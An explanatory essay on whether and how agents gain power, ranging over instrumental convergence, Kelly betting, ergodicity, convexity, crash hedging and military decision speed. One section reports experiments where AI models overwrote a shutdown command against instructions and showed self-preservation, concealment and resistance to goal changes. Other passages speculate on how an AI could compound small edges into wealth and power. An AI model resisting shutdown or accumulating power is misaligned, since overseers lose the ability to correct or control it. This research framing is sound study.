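*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) partly defends the original thesis. It measures power by the range of probabilities an agent can give to different final outcomes. A surviving agent can usually produce the same outcome as its death would have by doing nothing, so survival does not narrow that range and typically widens it. Free information cannot narrow it either, because the agent can always ignore what it learns.

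The two disagree mainly because they model goals differently. Gallow's agent can care about how it reaches an outcome, while Tarsney's cares only about the final outcome. In Gallow's model, being dead and being alive but inactive are therefore different results, and an agent with random desires may prefer either. Tarsney's assumption is closer to the tasks people usually give AI systems, such as raising profits or curing a disease. But designers also tell systems how to behave while pursuing those goals, for example to obey the law and accept correction. If those instructions work, they make resources and survival less attractive as means.

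Tarsney also proves that nobody can rank all positions by power without knowing something about the agent's goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them, which leaves the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, which leaves a sixth for each of the rest. The first position is better for an agent that wants to avoid a particular outcome, while the second is better for one that wants to bring a particular outcome about.

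| Agent's goal | Chance of success if it can rule out one outcome | Chance of success if it can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid one bad outcome | 100% | 83% |
| Reach one good outcome | 33% | 50% |

An easily satisfied agent prefers the first position, and a hard-to-please agent prefers the second. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting behavior in a world of many competing agents, where gaining power requires sacrifices and is risky. It is more useful for predicting the behavior of an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, which would let the agent bring about almost any outcome it wanted.

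### Experiments with current models

Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems seek power in practice. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review of research on scheming by AI, describes an experiment in which models received an instruction to shut themselves down while solving a series of maths problems. The models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when the researchers had explicitly told them not to. The thesis predicts this, since a system that is off can't finish the problems. But a habit of completing tasks, learned in training, would produce the same behaviour without any reasoning about survival.

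Azarm and Wei (2026), in *SysAdmin*, had seven leading models run a realistic computer system and looked for self-preservation, resource acquisition, concealment and two other kinds of power-seeking. Across 2,800 tasks, they estimated rates of between 0 and about 5% per model, though 5% would be high for a system that performs millions of tasks. When they explicitly told models to seek power, their method detected it every time. Resistance to changes in the models' goals was more common than power-seeking, which fits Gallow's prediction better than Bostrom's longer list, but one benchmark is not conclusive.

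Training can raise or lower the rate of behaviour such as power-seeking, deception or resistance to oversight. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) measured this rate in versions of the open language model OLMo-3 from different stages of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The rate was 25.0% before this training, rose to 46.1% after about 200 steps and fell to 11.8% by the end. In preliminary results for a larger version, it fell from 35.5% at the start to 22.4% at the end. If more optimisation always brought out more power-seeking, the rate should have kept rising. These results support Thorstad's view that the details of training matter more than a count of possible goals. However, none of these tests gave a model a realistic chance of near-absolute power, the case in which Tarsney expects the tendency to be strongest.

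### Which options are worth holding

An agent can gather money, energy, computing power and information, and avoid losses that would end its activity, without forecasting which future will arrive. Each step can be worth taking even without a long-range plan, so the agent can gain power in a way the sceptical argument doesn't cover. Tarsney's result about incomplete rankings mainly limits outsiders who don't know what the agent wants. The agent may know its own goals well, but it still needs some idea of where each option could lead.

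Keeping options open also uses resources, so the agent has to choose which ones to keep. The owner of the factory site should pay up to 773 − 600 = 173 for the right to wait a year, but only if the price could fall far enough to make the factory a mistake. If it could fall only to 150, the right would be worth nothing. The owner does not have to predict the price but does need to know roughly how far it could fall. Gallow also points out that having more options than others can provoke resentment and competition, so an agent that openly stockpiles resources may lose some of the freedom it was trying to gain.

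General resources such as money reduce the need for this kind of judgement, because their owner can decide later what to turn them into. That works only if the owner can convert them quickly enough, and nobody could build a new Thames Barrier at short notice, however much money they had.

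## Compounding small advantages through repeated bets

An agent can build up general resources without a long-range plan if it has a small advantage that it can use many times. A bettor's advantage is called the edge, which is the expected profit per unit staked. Someone who wins an even-money bet 55% of the time has an edge of 0.55 − 0.45, or 10%.

Staking everything on every bet gives the highest average profit, but the bettor loses all the money at the first loss, and the chance of winning even ten bets in a row is only 0.25%. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Telephone Laboratories like Black and Bode, worked out which stake makes wealth grow fastest in the long run in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956).

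### Kelly's rule

Suppose a bettor always stakes a fraction f of current wealth on an even-money bet that wins with probability p. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many bets, the share of wins settles close to p, so the growth per bet, as a natural logarithm, is

g = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

Growth is highest where a small change in f makes no difference to g:

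p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), which gives f = 2p − 1

For an even-money bet, 2p − 1 is also the edge. A bettor with a 55% chance of winning should therefore stake 10% of current wealth. That wealth then grows by about 0.5% per bet and doubles in about 138 bets. With a 51% chance, the right stake is 2%, and doubling takes about 3,470 bets.

The table shows what happens to a starting wealth of 1 over a thousand bets with a 55% chance of winning.

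| Stake | Growth per bet | Wealth after 550 wins and 450 losses | Average wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.38% | 43 | 147 |
| 10% (Kelly) | 0.50% | 150 | 21,000 |
| 20% | −0.01% | 0.87 | 400 million |
| 30% | −1.6% | less than a millionth | 7 trillion |

Staking half the Kelly fraction keeps three quarters of the growth, while staking twice the Kelly fraction removes all of it. The huge averages in the last two rows come from extremely rare runs of luck, and almost every bettor who stakes that much ends up with far less.

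For a small edge e, betting the Kelly stake yields growth of about e²/2 per bet, or ne²/2 over n bets. An edge one-tenth the size therefore needs a hundred times as many bets for the same growth. Someone who is right 51% of the time and bets a hundred times a month grows their money about as fast as someone who is right 60% of the time and bets once a month. Betting more often can make up for weaker predictions, and neither bettor needs to predict anything beyond the next bet.

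Luck matters for a long time, though. After 138 bets, each with a 55% chance of winning, a Kelly bettor still has about a 28% chance of being poorer than at the start. The bettor needs about 1,100 such bets for a 95% chance of being ahead, and about 27,000 if the chance of winning each bet is 51%. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* likewise finds that the "long run" can be very long for risky bets such as business ventures.

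### An edge is a prediction

Kelly was mainly interested in information. He imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games before the bookmakers hear them. If the wire is never wrong, it supplies one bit per game, and the gambler can stake everything and double the money each time. If it is wrong 10% of the time, it supplies 0.53 bits, like the faulty sensor on the light switch. The gambler should then stake 80% of the money, and wealth grows by a factor of 2^0.53, or 1.44, per game.

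One bit of information lets a bettor double their money once. A 55% chance of winning an even-money bet provides 0.0072 bits, so the bettor needs 138 bets to accumulate one bit.

Only information that the odds do not already contain counts. If the bookmaker takes no cut, a Kelly bettor divides all of their wealth among the outcomes in proportion to how likely they think each one is. (With 55% on heads and 45% on tails, most of the money cancels out and leaves a net stake of 10% on heads.) The growth is then

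growth per bet = error of the odds − error of the bettor's beliefs

The error of a set of probabilities q is the sum of p ln(p/q) over all outcomes, where p is the true probability of each. Suppose a coin lands heads 55% of the time, the odds imply 50%, and the bettor believes 60% and so stakes 20% of their capital. The bettor's error is about the same as that of the odds, so their capital doesn't grow, as in the third row of the table. Repeated betting replaces one long-range forecast with many short-range ones, but capital grows only if these are at least slightly better than the forecasts behind the odds.

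A small advantage must also exceed the cost of each bet. If a bookmaker charges 2% of every stake, someone who wins 51% of even-money bets has no edge left, and placing more bets won't help.

### The coin-flipping experiment

Haghani and Dewey (2017), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, tested whether people can use an edge they are told about. They gave 61 people, mostly economics and finance students and young finance professionals, $25 each to bet on a simulated coin, and told them it would land heads 60% of the time. Players could bet any amount on heads or tails for half an hour, long enough for about 300 flips, and keep whatever they had at the end. Payouts were capped at $250, but players learned the figure only if they came close to it.

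Under Kelly's rule, a player stakes 20% of their current money on heads every time. In simulations, players who always staked between 10% and 20% reached the cap 95% of the time. Only 21% of the real players reached it, counting anyone who finished with at least $200, and 28% went bust. The average payout was $91.

The average stake was a sensible 15% of the player's money, but most players varied their stakes erratically, and some raised them after losing. Eighteen players staked everything on a single flip. Forty-one bet on tails at least once, and those who did so most often tended to do it after a string of heads. Only five had heard of Kelly's formula, and two of those did little better than break even or double their money.

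These players had a large edge and knew it, so poor forecasting did not cause their failure. An AI system that sized its bets correctly would have beaten most of them without predicting any better. But $25 is not much to lose, and some players may have gambled for fun, so the experiment probably exaggerates how badly they would handle their savings.

### Which traders come to dominate a market

Suppose two Kelly bettors start with equal wealth and bet against each other on a coin that lands heads 55% of the time. One correctly believes the chance of heads is 55%, and the other believes it is 50%. Each toss multiplies the ratio of their wealth by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to the result. After 550 heads in 1,000 tosses, the accurate bettor has 150 times as much as the other, or 99.3% of all the money.

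*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) proves a much more general result for complete markets, in which traders can bet on every possible event. Whether a trader survives in the long run depends only on the trader's beliefs and on how much the trader values the future, which affects saving. Other things being equal, traders have an advantage if they learn by Bayes's rule and their initial hypotheses include the truth. Among these traders, those with fewer unknown quantities to learn have the advantage.

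Saving can matter more than accuracy. In the coin example, accuracy gives a bettor an advantage of about 0.5% per toss, so if the accurate bettor spent an extra 1% of their wealth between tosses, the other bettor would end up with nearly all the wealth.

Real markets are incomplete, because nobody can buy a claim on most future events. Blume and Easley show that in such markets accurate traders may fail to take over, and attitudes to risk can affect who survives. Their later work shows that even in complete markets, the earlier conditions for survival were necessary but not sufficient. In theory, then, better forecasters tend to win but are not certain to.

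### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson spent decades arguing against Kelly's rule as general advice. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (2011, a reprint of a 1979 paper), he concedes that someone who maximises growth will almost certainly end up richer than Samuelson would. But a bettor may reasonably care about other things too, such as how bad the unlikely outcomes are.

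Economists describe such preferences with a utility function, which gives a value to each level of wealth w. Kelly's rule maximises the average of ln w. A more cautious person might maximise the average of −1/w, which falls steeply as wealth approaches zero. With a 55% chance of winning, this person should stake 5% of their wealth instead of Kelly's 10%, however many bets remain.

Eden, Samuelson and Steiner explain why the number of bets makes no difference in *The Importance of Unlikely Events* (2026). (This Samuelson is Larry, not Paul.) As the horizon lengthens, long runs of bad luck become rarer but more damaging, and for a cautious investor the damage outweighs the rarity. Such an investor behaves like a Kelly bettor with pessimistic beliefs. The person in the example bets as if the chance of winning were 52.5%.

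Eden and colleagues also find that an investor with constant relative risk aversion, the standard assumption in economics, would not give up even a tiny part of their long-run growth rate to learn what share of future bets will win. This supports the idea that repeated betting needs no long-range forecast. But the finding covers only the overall share of wins, and knowing which bets will win would be very valuable, as Kelly's private wire shows.

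Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, accepts Samuelson's points as theoretically correct and illustrates them with 1,000 simulated bettors. Each bettor starts with a wealth of 1,000 and makes 700 bets with a 14% edge.

| | Kelly stakes | Half Kelly stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Worst result | 18 | 145 |
| Median result | 17,269 | 8,043 |
| Share who end up ahead | 87% | 95% |
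| Share who end up with over 100,000 | 16.6% | 0.1% |

Ziemba argues that the rule is still valuable in practice, often with smaller stakes. Samuelson's objection is sound as advice to investors but less relevant to a contest for resources, where the outcome depends on how much each side has, not on how comfortable it was with the risks.

### Ergodicity economics

The physicist Ole Peters believes that economists misunderstand the problem at a deeper level. In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019), he describes a coin toss that adds 50% to a player's wealth or takes away 40%. The average gain is 5% per toss. But a win followed by a loss multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so over time nearly every player loses about 5% per toss.

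A quantity is ergodic if its average over time equals its expected value. Wealth in this game is not ergodic, and Peters argues that economists wrongly assume it is, then invent psychological reasons for people's caution. In his view, people want their wealth to grow over time, so they should maximise average profit when gains add up and average logarithmic growth when gains multiply. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) shows that each of these growth rates corresponds to a particular utility function, so maximising growth and maximising expected utility often lead to the same choice.

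Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility theory makes no assumption about averages over time. They also give an example in which the average growth rate is a poor guide to choice. Someone with $10,000 faces three rounds of one of two processes. The first divides wealth by 1,000 every round. The second multiplies it by 10 in all but one case in 10,000, when it wipes out practically everything. The first has the higher average growth rate because that rate is calculated from logarithms, and a near-total loss has an extremely large negative logarithm. Yet almost anyone would prefer the second, which has a greater than 99.9% chance of leaving them with $10 million.

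Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, complains that ergodicity economics makes few testable predictions. One of them is how much a person will invest in shares. If shares return 5 percentage points a year more than cash, with a volatility of 20%, maximising growth means investing 125% of one's wealth in them, partly with borrowed money. Expected utility theory divides this figure by the investor's risk aversion, so someone with a risk aversion of 3 would invest 42%.

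*Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 58 people in Copenhagen that seems to weaken the charge that nobody can test the approach. Participants chose between gambles in two games, one with gains that added up and one with gains that multiplied. All 58 were more cautious when gains multiplied, and their choices were closer to what maximises growth than to what a fixed attitude to risk would predict. Peters is a co-author, but the team registered the design and analysis in advance.

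The experiment rules out only a simple version of expected utility theory, in which people treat every choice as if it were their last. Doctor and colleagues had already objected to this assumption in an earlier experiment, because people who care about their final payout may also play the two games differently. Participants who were cautious in one game tended to be cautious in the other, so personality still matters.

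AI systems can also get the arithmetic of repeated bets wrong. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) describes agents that choose how much of their wealth to risk on a version of Peters's coin toss. Agents trained with a standard algorithm to maximise their expected return ended up with less than they started with. If they had risked a quarter of their wealth on each toss, the fraction given by Kelly's method, it would have grown by about 0.6% per toss.

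### What limits compounding

Bets that depend on the same events count as fewer bets. If many simultaneous bets of equal size have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, a hundred of them are equivalent to about nine independent bets, and no number of them is equivalent to more than ten. A thousand copies of one AI model might gain little by betting at the same time if they share the same blind spots. Overlooking a correlation can also lead a bettor to stake too much. Someone who stakes 10% on each of three bets that all depend on one event has staked 30% on that event and, according to the first table, will lose 1.6% per round.

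Small edges are also hard to measure. A bettor needs about 10,000 results before a win rate of 51% is two standard errors above 50%, and the edge may have disappeared by then. Staking half the Kelly fraction gives some protection against overestimating the edge, because it is still the right stake if the true edge is half the estimate.

As a bettor's wealth grows, the opportunity to profit eventually runs out. At 0.5% growth per bet, $1,000 would become over a trillion dollars in about 4,200 bets, but nobody could cover bets that large. Kelly noted that betting on an underpriced outcome worsens its odds, and thought the same probably happens in the stock market. In the example of two bettors, the accurate one can at most double their wealth, because the other then has nothing left to lose.

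Opponents may also refuse to keep playing. Haghani and Dewey capped payouts in their coin-flipping experiment because a Kelly bettor who played 300 flips without a cap would have won over $3 million on average, though the median would have been about $10,500. Casinos bar players who count cards well. Political or military rivals who keep losing small contests can form an alliance, change the rules or start a larger fight.

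### Which contests for power are like this

Kelly considered it essential that the bettor be able to reinvest winnings and vary the stakes. In his example, a gambler's wife allows him to bet one dollar a week but not to reinvest his winnings. He should stake the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected profit, but his winnings will add up without compounding.

Trading, lending and insurance meet both conditions well. A company also does if it tests thousands of small changes to its products, keeps those that work and spends the profits on more tests. An AI with a slight advantage in such activities could become rich without forecasting far ahead, and wealth would give it options in other areas.

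Elections partly suit a strategy of compounding small advantages, because winners can use their office to help win the next election, but they are held too rarely. At one every four years, 138 bets would take 552 years. Hackers can make many attempts using few resources, but the attempts are not independent, because defenders who notice one may block the rest.

A coup or a decisive battle hardly fits this strategy. The attacker can't stake 2% of an army on it and try again if that fails, and a defeat may end the attacker's ability to make further bets. An agent could still use many small bets to gather the money and equipment for a large one, and so improve its odds. But if the last step to power is a single gamble, the agent has to judge that gamble separately, and it may learn little about the chance of success from its earlier record in the markets.

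## Strategies that gain from volatility

A bettor who follows Kelly's rule needs slightly better predictions than the odds imply, but some payoffs make money on average even for someone who can't predict which way things will move. Suppose a position gains 3 for every unit a price rises and loses 1 for every unit it falls. If the price is equally likely to rise or fall by a given amount, the average profit grows with that amount.

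| Size of swing | Profit if the price rises | Profit if the price falls | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | −2 | 2 |
| 4 | 12 | −4 | 4 |

A convex payoff gains more from a favourable change than it loses from an unfavourable one of the same size. A concave payoff does the opposite. If a position gained 1 from a favourable change and lost 3 from an equal unfavourable one, bigger swings would mean bigger average losses.

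The general rule is Jensen's inequality, which the mathematician Johan Jensen published in 1906. For a convex payoff f and an uncertain quantity X,

E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X])

In words, the average payoff is at least as high as the payoff from the average. Taleb and West (2022), in *Working With Convex Responses*, measure the difference by comparing an uneven pair of values with an even one:

gain from swings of size λ = ½[f(x + λ) + f(x − λ)] − f(x)

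For a smooth curve and small swings, the gain is about ½λ² times the second derivative of f, which measures how sharply the curve bends, so doubling the swings quadruples the gain. In the table, doubling the swings only doubles the gain because that payoff consists of two straight lines.

The owner still needs to know something about the direction. If the chance of a rise is p, the average profit from a swing of 1 is 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1, which is positive only if p is above 25%.

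### Antifragility

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, coined the word "antifragile" for things that benefit from volatility. Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, gave the idea a formal definition, which starts from fragility. Let s be the average shortfall below some reference level, counting outcomes above that level as zero. Let ξ be the part of s that comes from outcomes below a danger level K. Then

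fragility at K = dξ/ds, the rate at which ξ grows as s grows

Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 10, and K is −20. Outcomes below −20 contribute 0.54 to the average shortfall. If the standard deviation rises by a fifth, to 12, their contribution more than doubles, to 1.19. But if a contract limits losses to 10, no outcome falls below −20, and the fragility below K is zero whatever the standard deviation.

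A payoff is robust if its fragility stays under a chosen limit at every level below K. To be antifragile over some range of gains, it must be robust on the downside. Its gains in that range must also respond to upside volatility at least as strongly as the underlying variable does, after adjusting for scale. An insured house is robust because a fire costs the owner only the deductible, but it is not antifragile because the owner does not profit from fires.

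An option is one source of convexity. The owner of the factory site gained from wider price swings because they had the right not to build. But a payoff can be curved without anyone having a choice. Taleb and Douady imagine a government whose deficit will be 75 billion if unemployment is 8%, 200 billion if it is 9%, and 550 billion if it is 10%. If 8% and 10% are equally likely, the average deficit is 312.5 billion, but a forecast based on the average rate of 9% gives 200 billion. The government's position is concave, so uncertainty about unemployment raises its expected deficit.

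### Barbells and trial and error

In a barbell strategy, an investor puts most of a portfolio in very safe assets and the rest in risky ones with large possible gains. With 80 out of 100 in safe assets, the investor cannot lose more than 20, even if the risky ones become worthless. Someone who puts all 100 in moderately risky shares may also expect to lose no more than 20, but that expectation depends on an estimate of how bad a crash could be. The barbell investor doesn't need this estimate, as long as inflation or a default doesn't reduce the value of the safe assets.

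In *Understanding Is a Poor Substitute for Convexity (Antifragility)* (2012), Taleb argues that trial and error works for the same reason. A cook who adds a spice to hummus keeps the new recipe only if it tastes better. Suppose such experiments change the quality by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point. Keeping only the improvements then gives an average gain of 0.4 points per experiment. If the standard deviation is 2, the gain is 0.8. Even if the average experiment makes the dish 1 point worse, a standard deviation of 3 gives an average gain of 0.76.

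Taleb points out that Gerhard Domagk and others found the first antimicrobial drugs by testing hundreds of dyes, without understanding much of the biology. One trial in a thousand may produce half of all the gains, and nobody knows beforehand which one. Taleb therefore recommends making trials cheap and dividing the budget equally among as many as possible.

Venture capital is an example of such a portfolio. An investor in a start-up can lose only the money invested but may get it back many times over. *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven't Changed Much* (Levine, 2019) reports data from the investment firm Correlation Ventures on more than 21,000 financings between 2004 and 2013. Almost two thirds lost money, and about 4% returned more than ten times the investment. A later update found much the same. If each investment has an independent 4% chance of such a return, the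 chance of at least one is 34% for a fund with 10 investments, 87% for a fund with 50, and 98% for a fund with 100.

A big win doesn't guarantee a profit. Suppose that out of 100 equal investments, 65 return nothing, 31 return double and 4 return ten times the investment. The fund gets back 102 for every 100 invested, before fees. According to a16z's *Performance data and the Babe Ruth effect in venture capital*, the biggest wins average around 20 times the investment in good funds and almost 70 times in great ones. If the four biggest wins in the example were that large, the fund would get back 142 or 342. Funds with larger wins will rank higher whether they chose better or were luckier, so these figures can't be used to tell skill from luck. If the great funds did choose better, knowledge still matters a great deal in a convex strategy.

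### What convexity costs

If anyone could buy the position in the first table, and traders expected swings of 1, its price would rise to about 1. A buyer would then profit only if the swings were larger than expected. So buying convexity in a market is a bet on volatility, and the buyer again needs a better forecast than the market's.

Buyers of insurance against stock-market crashes have mostly lost money on it. They use put options, which give the owner the right to sell at a fixed price. The VIX index estimates from option prices how much the US market will fluctuate over the next 30 days. Dubach reports in *Long Volatility Premium* that the index averaged 19.3% between 1990 and 2018, while the volatility that followed averaged 15.1%.

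Harvey, Hoyle and colleagues (2019), in *The Best of Strategies for the Worst of Times*, examined buying one-month puts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, every month from 1985 to 2018. The strategy made money in all eight periods when the index fell by more than 15%, but it cost so much the other 86% of the time that they judged it too expensive to be a viable hedge. All of them worked for or advised Man Group, which offers other defensive strategies. Klement, in *Against Cassandras*, gives the S&P 500's return since 2004 as 9.2% a year, against 6.6% with monthly puts. At those rates, $100 would grow to about $581 in twenty years without the puts and $359 with them.

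Selling this insurance has been profitable but dangerous. *Option Strategies* cites research in which sellers of straddles, which pay their owners when the market moves sharply in either direction, earned an average of 3.15% a week. It also quotes a letter from the fund manager Victor Niederhoffer telling investors that they had all "suffered some very large losses".

Put options, which insure against market crashes, may no longer be overpriced. In *The Decline of the Variance Risk Premium*, Dew-Becker and Giglio (2025) compared the returns on puts with the returns their market exposure would justify. The average difference divided by its volatility was −0.6 before May 2012 and 0.09 afterwards. They attribute the change to lower trading frictions and to dealers carrying less of the risk. Puts should still lose money on average because shares tend to rise, but their recent losses are about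 what one would expect if the reduction in market risk were fairly priced.

Feedback can produce a convex payoff without options. Dew-Becker and Giglio also constructed synthetic puts, using a rule that bets more heavily against the market as it falls and less heavily as it recovers. In data from 1926 to 2022, the rule gave substantial protection in the five worst crashes and cost no more than its market exposure justified. Trading costs would have made it impractical for most investors during most of that period, and the market could fall too quickly for the rule to adjust. Harvey and colleagues found that trend-following, which adds to winning positions and cuts losing ones, also did well across the eight market falls they studied.

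### The dispute over crash insurance

In 2017 CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, hired two firms to insure some of its shares against a crash. One was Universa, which Taleb advises. According to Bloomberg's *Calpers Missed a $1 Billion Payday by Scrapping Market Hedge*, the insurance cost about $140 million in the year to June 2019. CalPERS decided this was too expensive and had given up the Universa position by January 2020.

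The S&P 500 then fell by 34% between 19 February and 23 March. Universa reported a return of 3,612% for March. CalPERS missed a payout of more than $1 billion, though it had kept the other firm's hedge long enough to make several hundred million dollars. Ben Meng, the fund's chief investment officer, warned against judging a decision by its result. In Bloomberg's *Calpers CIO Says His Hedges Worked Better Than Taleb's*, the fund said its alternatives had offset $11 billion of losses.

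Meng's warning is sound, because a single crash cannot show whether the insurance was worth buying. The missed billion would have paid for the programme for about seven years at its 2019 cost. BSIC, a student investment club, cites an estimate that Universa's gains equalled five years of premiums in March 2020 and twenty years in 2008. The insurance loses money if crashes like that of 2020 come once a decade, and makes a large profit if they come every three years. The buyer therefore needs a rough idea of how often crashes happen, but doesn't need to predict the date of the next one.

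The investment firm AQR warned that headlines about March 2020 usually left out the long-term cost of such hedges. According to Hedge Fund Alpha's *An AQR Warning and a 3,612% Return*, AQR also argued that slow, prolonged declines hurt long-term investors more than short, sharp ones. Taleb dismissed the comparison between AQR's approach and Universa's. AMWatch's *An AQR warning and a 3,612 % return* explains that AQR had studied baskets of puts, not the combination of shares and insurance that Universa recommends. BSIC gives that combination as 96.67% in an S&P 500 fund and 3.33% in Universa's fund. Universa told investors that this combination had beaten the S&P 500 since March 2008.

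That starting date favours Universa, because the worst of the 2008 crash came within months. Advisor Perspectives' *Empirical support for tail risk strategies* (2020) supports Taleb's view, but it had to infer what Universa buys. Alpha Architect's *The long volatility premium* objects that critics usually compare shares plus puts with shares alone, although the insured portfolio carries less risk. An investor with insurance might safely hold more shares, and a fair test would allow for that. The public evidence shows that routinely buying standard puts was a poor investment for decades, but it doesn't settle whether Universa's version was better.

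### Convexity without a seller

Taleb responds to the objection about price by arguing that traded options are a special case. The buyer of a traded option pays a seller, and trading tends to remove excess profits, but a scientist does not have to buy the right to make a discovery. He also rejects the comparison of research to buying lottery tickets, because lotteries are overpriced and have a known top prize, whereas the value of a discovery has no known limit.

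This is true of many discoveries, but trials still cost money, and competition can raise the price of promising ones. Investors who know a start-up could be worth a fortune will bid more for its shares. LifeSciVC's *Correlation's Fresh Look At Venture Capital Returns* (2013) describes a common claim that American venture capital did worse than public shares in the 2000s, but reports deal-by-deal data that partly contradict it.

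Convexity is probably cheapest where other people overlook it or cannot tolerate waiting for the payoff. CalPERS paid only 0.04% of its assets a year for its insurance, but still dropped part of the coverage just before the crash. An AI system with patient owners might keep such protection longer. Greater intelligence could also help it find cheaper experiments and recognise a valuable result sooner.

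An agent that bets on rare, large payoffs can run out of money before one arrives. Suppose an experiment costs 1 and has a 1% chance of paying 150, so its average profit is 0.5. Someone who can afford 100 experiments has a 37% chance of never succeeding, and someone who can afford 300 still has a 5% chance. Under Kelly's rule, the agent would stake only about 0.3% of its wealth on each one. *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning* (Brown, 2026) argues that fortunes come less from being right than from how investors structure a trade, including its size, the cost of holding it and the time horizon.

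### Where the curve bends back

Taleb and West point out that any smooth response with a floor and a ceiling is convex near the floor and concave near the ceiling. They illustrate this with a standard dose-response curve for a drug, here 100 ÷ (1 + (10/x)¹⁰) for a dose of x. The table compares a steady dose with one that alternates between 2 units above and 2 units below it.

| Average dose | Response to steady doses | Average response to alternating doses |
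|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 25 |
| 12 | 86 | 73 |

The curve changes from convex to concave at a dose of about 9.8, so the same variation helps below that point and harms above it. Contests for power may follow a similar curve. A weak group with little to lose may gain from turmoil and so have a reason to cause it, while a group that already controls most of the resources has little to gain and much to lose.

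An agent therefore has to know where it is on the curve. Taleb and Douady propose a test that needs no probabilities. A bank that calculates its losses from a 15% fall in share prices should repeat the calculation for falls of 10% and 20%. If its losses grow more between 15% and 20% than between 10% and 15%, the bank is fragile to a crash. They mention Dexia, which got into financial trouble a few days after passing an official stress test. But the calculation needs a model that is roughly right about a 20% fall, which the bank may never have experienced. The limit on losses must also hold in a crisis. Taleb and Douady count an insured house as robust only by assuming that the insurer can pay, which is least certain when a disaster damages thousands of houses at once.

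## Mission command and decision speed in war

Armies have always had to act without reliable forecasts, partly because the enemy tries to make their forecasts wrong. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857, wrote in 1871 that the result of a battle changes the situation so much that "no human acumen is able to see beyond the first battle". The saying that no plan survives contact with the enemy is a paraphrase of this passage, according to WIST, a collection of quotations.

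Moltke planned in detail how to mobilise and assemble the army. After that, he gave officers an objective and let them choose the means. The German army wrote this method into its regulations in 1888, and the US Army now calls its own version mission command.

The U.S. Marine Corps' *Warfighting* distinguishes the task in an order from the intent behind it. In one example, the task is to control a bridge and the intent is to stop the enemy from escaping across the river. If the enemy heads for a ford instead, a unit that knows only its task will keep guarding the bridge, while one that knows the intent can move to the ford. As in Ashby's account of delegation, the commander chooses the target and the subordinates deal with the disturbances.

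Delegation also shortens delays. Suppose a patrol spots an enemy gun, and its report has to pass through two headquarters before its own artillery may fire. If each headquarters takes 25 minutes and the artillery needs another 10, the shells land an hour after the sighting. If the patrol can call the artillery directly, the shells land after 10 minutes. Under the American field regulations of 1905, officers were already supposed to avoid detailed instructions when the situation might change before an order arrived.

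The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) bases the method on competence, mutual trust and a shared understanding of the situation, all of which take time to build. It recommends tighter control when several units must act together, as in a river crossing, than in a pursuit. Commanders still have to plan ahead, but the Marine manual advises them to plan less precisely the further ahead they look. Junior leaders think minutes or hours ahead, while senior leaders think weeks or months ahead, mainly to prepare options.

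### Boyd's loop

John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who retired as a colonel in 1975, made decision speed part of a general theory of conflict. *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018) is a posthumous edition of his briefings. In Boyd's theory, each side repeatedly goes through four steps:

1. Observe what is happening.
2. Orient, which means interpreting the observations in the light of experience, culture and new information.
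3. Decide what to do. Boyd treated each decision as a hypothesis.
4. Act, which tests the hypothesis and produces something new to observe.

The theory is usually called the OODA loop, for observe, orient, decide and act. An early slide advises working at a faster tempo than the adversary or, better still, getting inside the adversary's loop. The slower side then keeps reacting to situations that have already changed, until it becomes confused and stops functioning as a whole. Robinson's *The Korean War and the OODA Loop* quotes the historian Martin van Creveld, who compared the slower side to a chess player who gets one move for every two of the opponent's.

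Boyd called orientation "the most important part of the OODA loop" because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. Speed alone is therefore not enough, though many people take the loop to mean that the faster side wins. In 1944, for example, the Allies deceived German commanders into expecting the main invasion near Calais. For weeks after the Normandy landings, the Germans kept strong forces near Calais to meet a second landing that never came. Faster reports from Normandy would not have helped them much while they still believed those landings were a diversion.

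Boyd also wanted to slow the opponent down, by hiding or distorting what the opponent could see and by acting unpredictably. According to Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness*, he came to regard "quickness" relative to the opponent as more important than raw speed. His last diagram of the loop, from 1995, has a path straight from orientation to action, without a separate decision. People who have trained together and see a situation the same way can use this path, which is why Boyd thought shared experience would let subordinates act quickly without detailed orders.

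Boyd is partly responsible for the simpler reading. Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop* reports that in 1989 he still described the loop as four steps in sequence, and that he drew the fuller version only in the 1990s.

### Hitting a gun that moves

Suppose the gun that the patrol spotted moves every 30 minutes. If the attacker's cycle, from sighting to impact, takes 60 minutes, the gun will have moved twice before the shells land. The attacker is acting on stale information, and more accurate shells would only hit the empty site more precisely. If the cycle takes 10 minutes, the shells hit whenever the patrol sees the gun during the first 20 minutes of its stay. If sightings are equally likely at any moment, this happens two thirds of the time. In general,

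chance of a hit = 1 − (cycle time ÷ time between moves)

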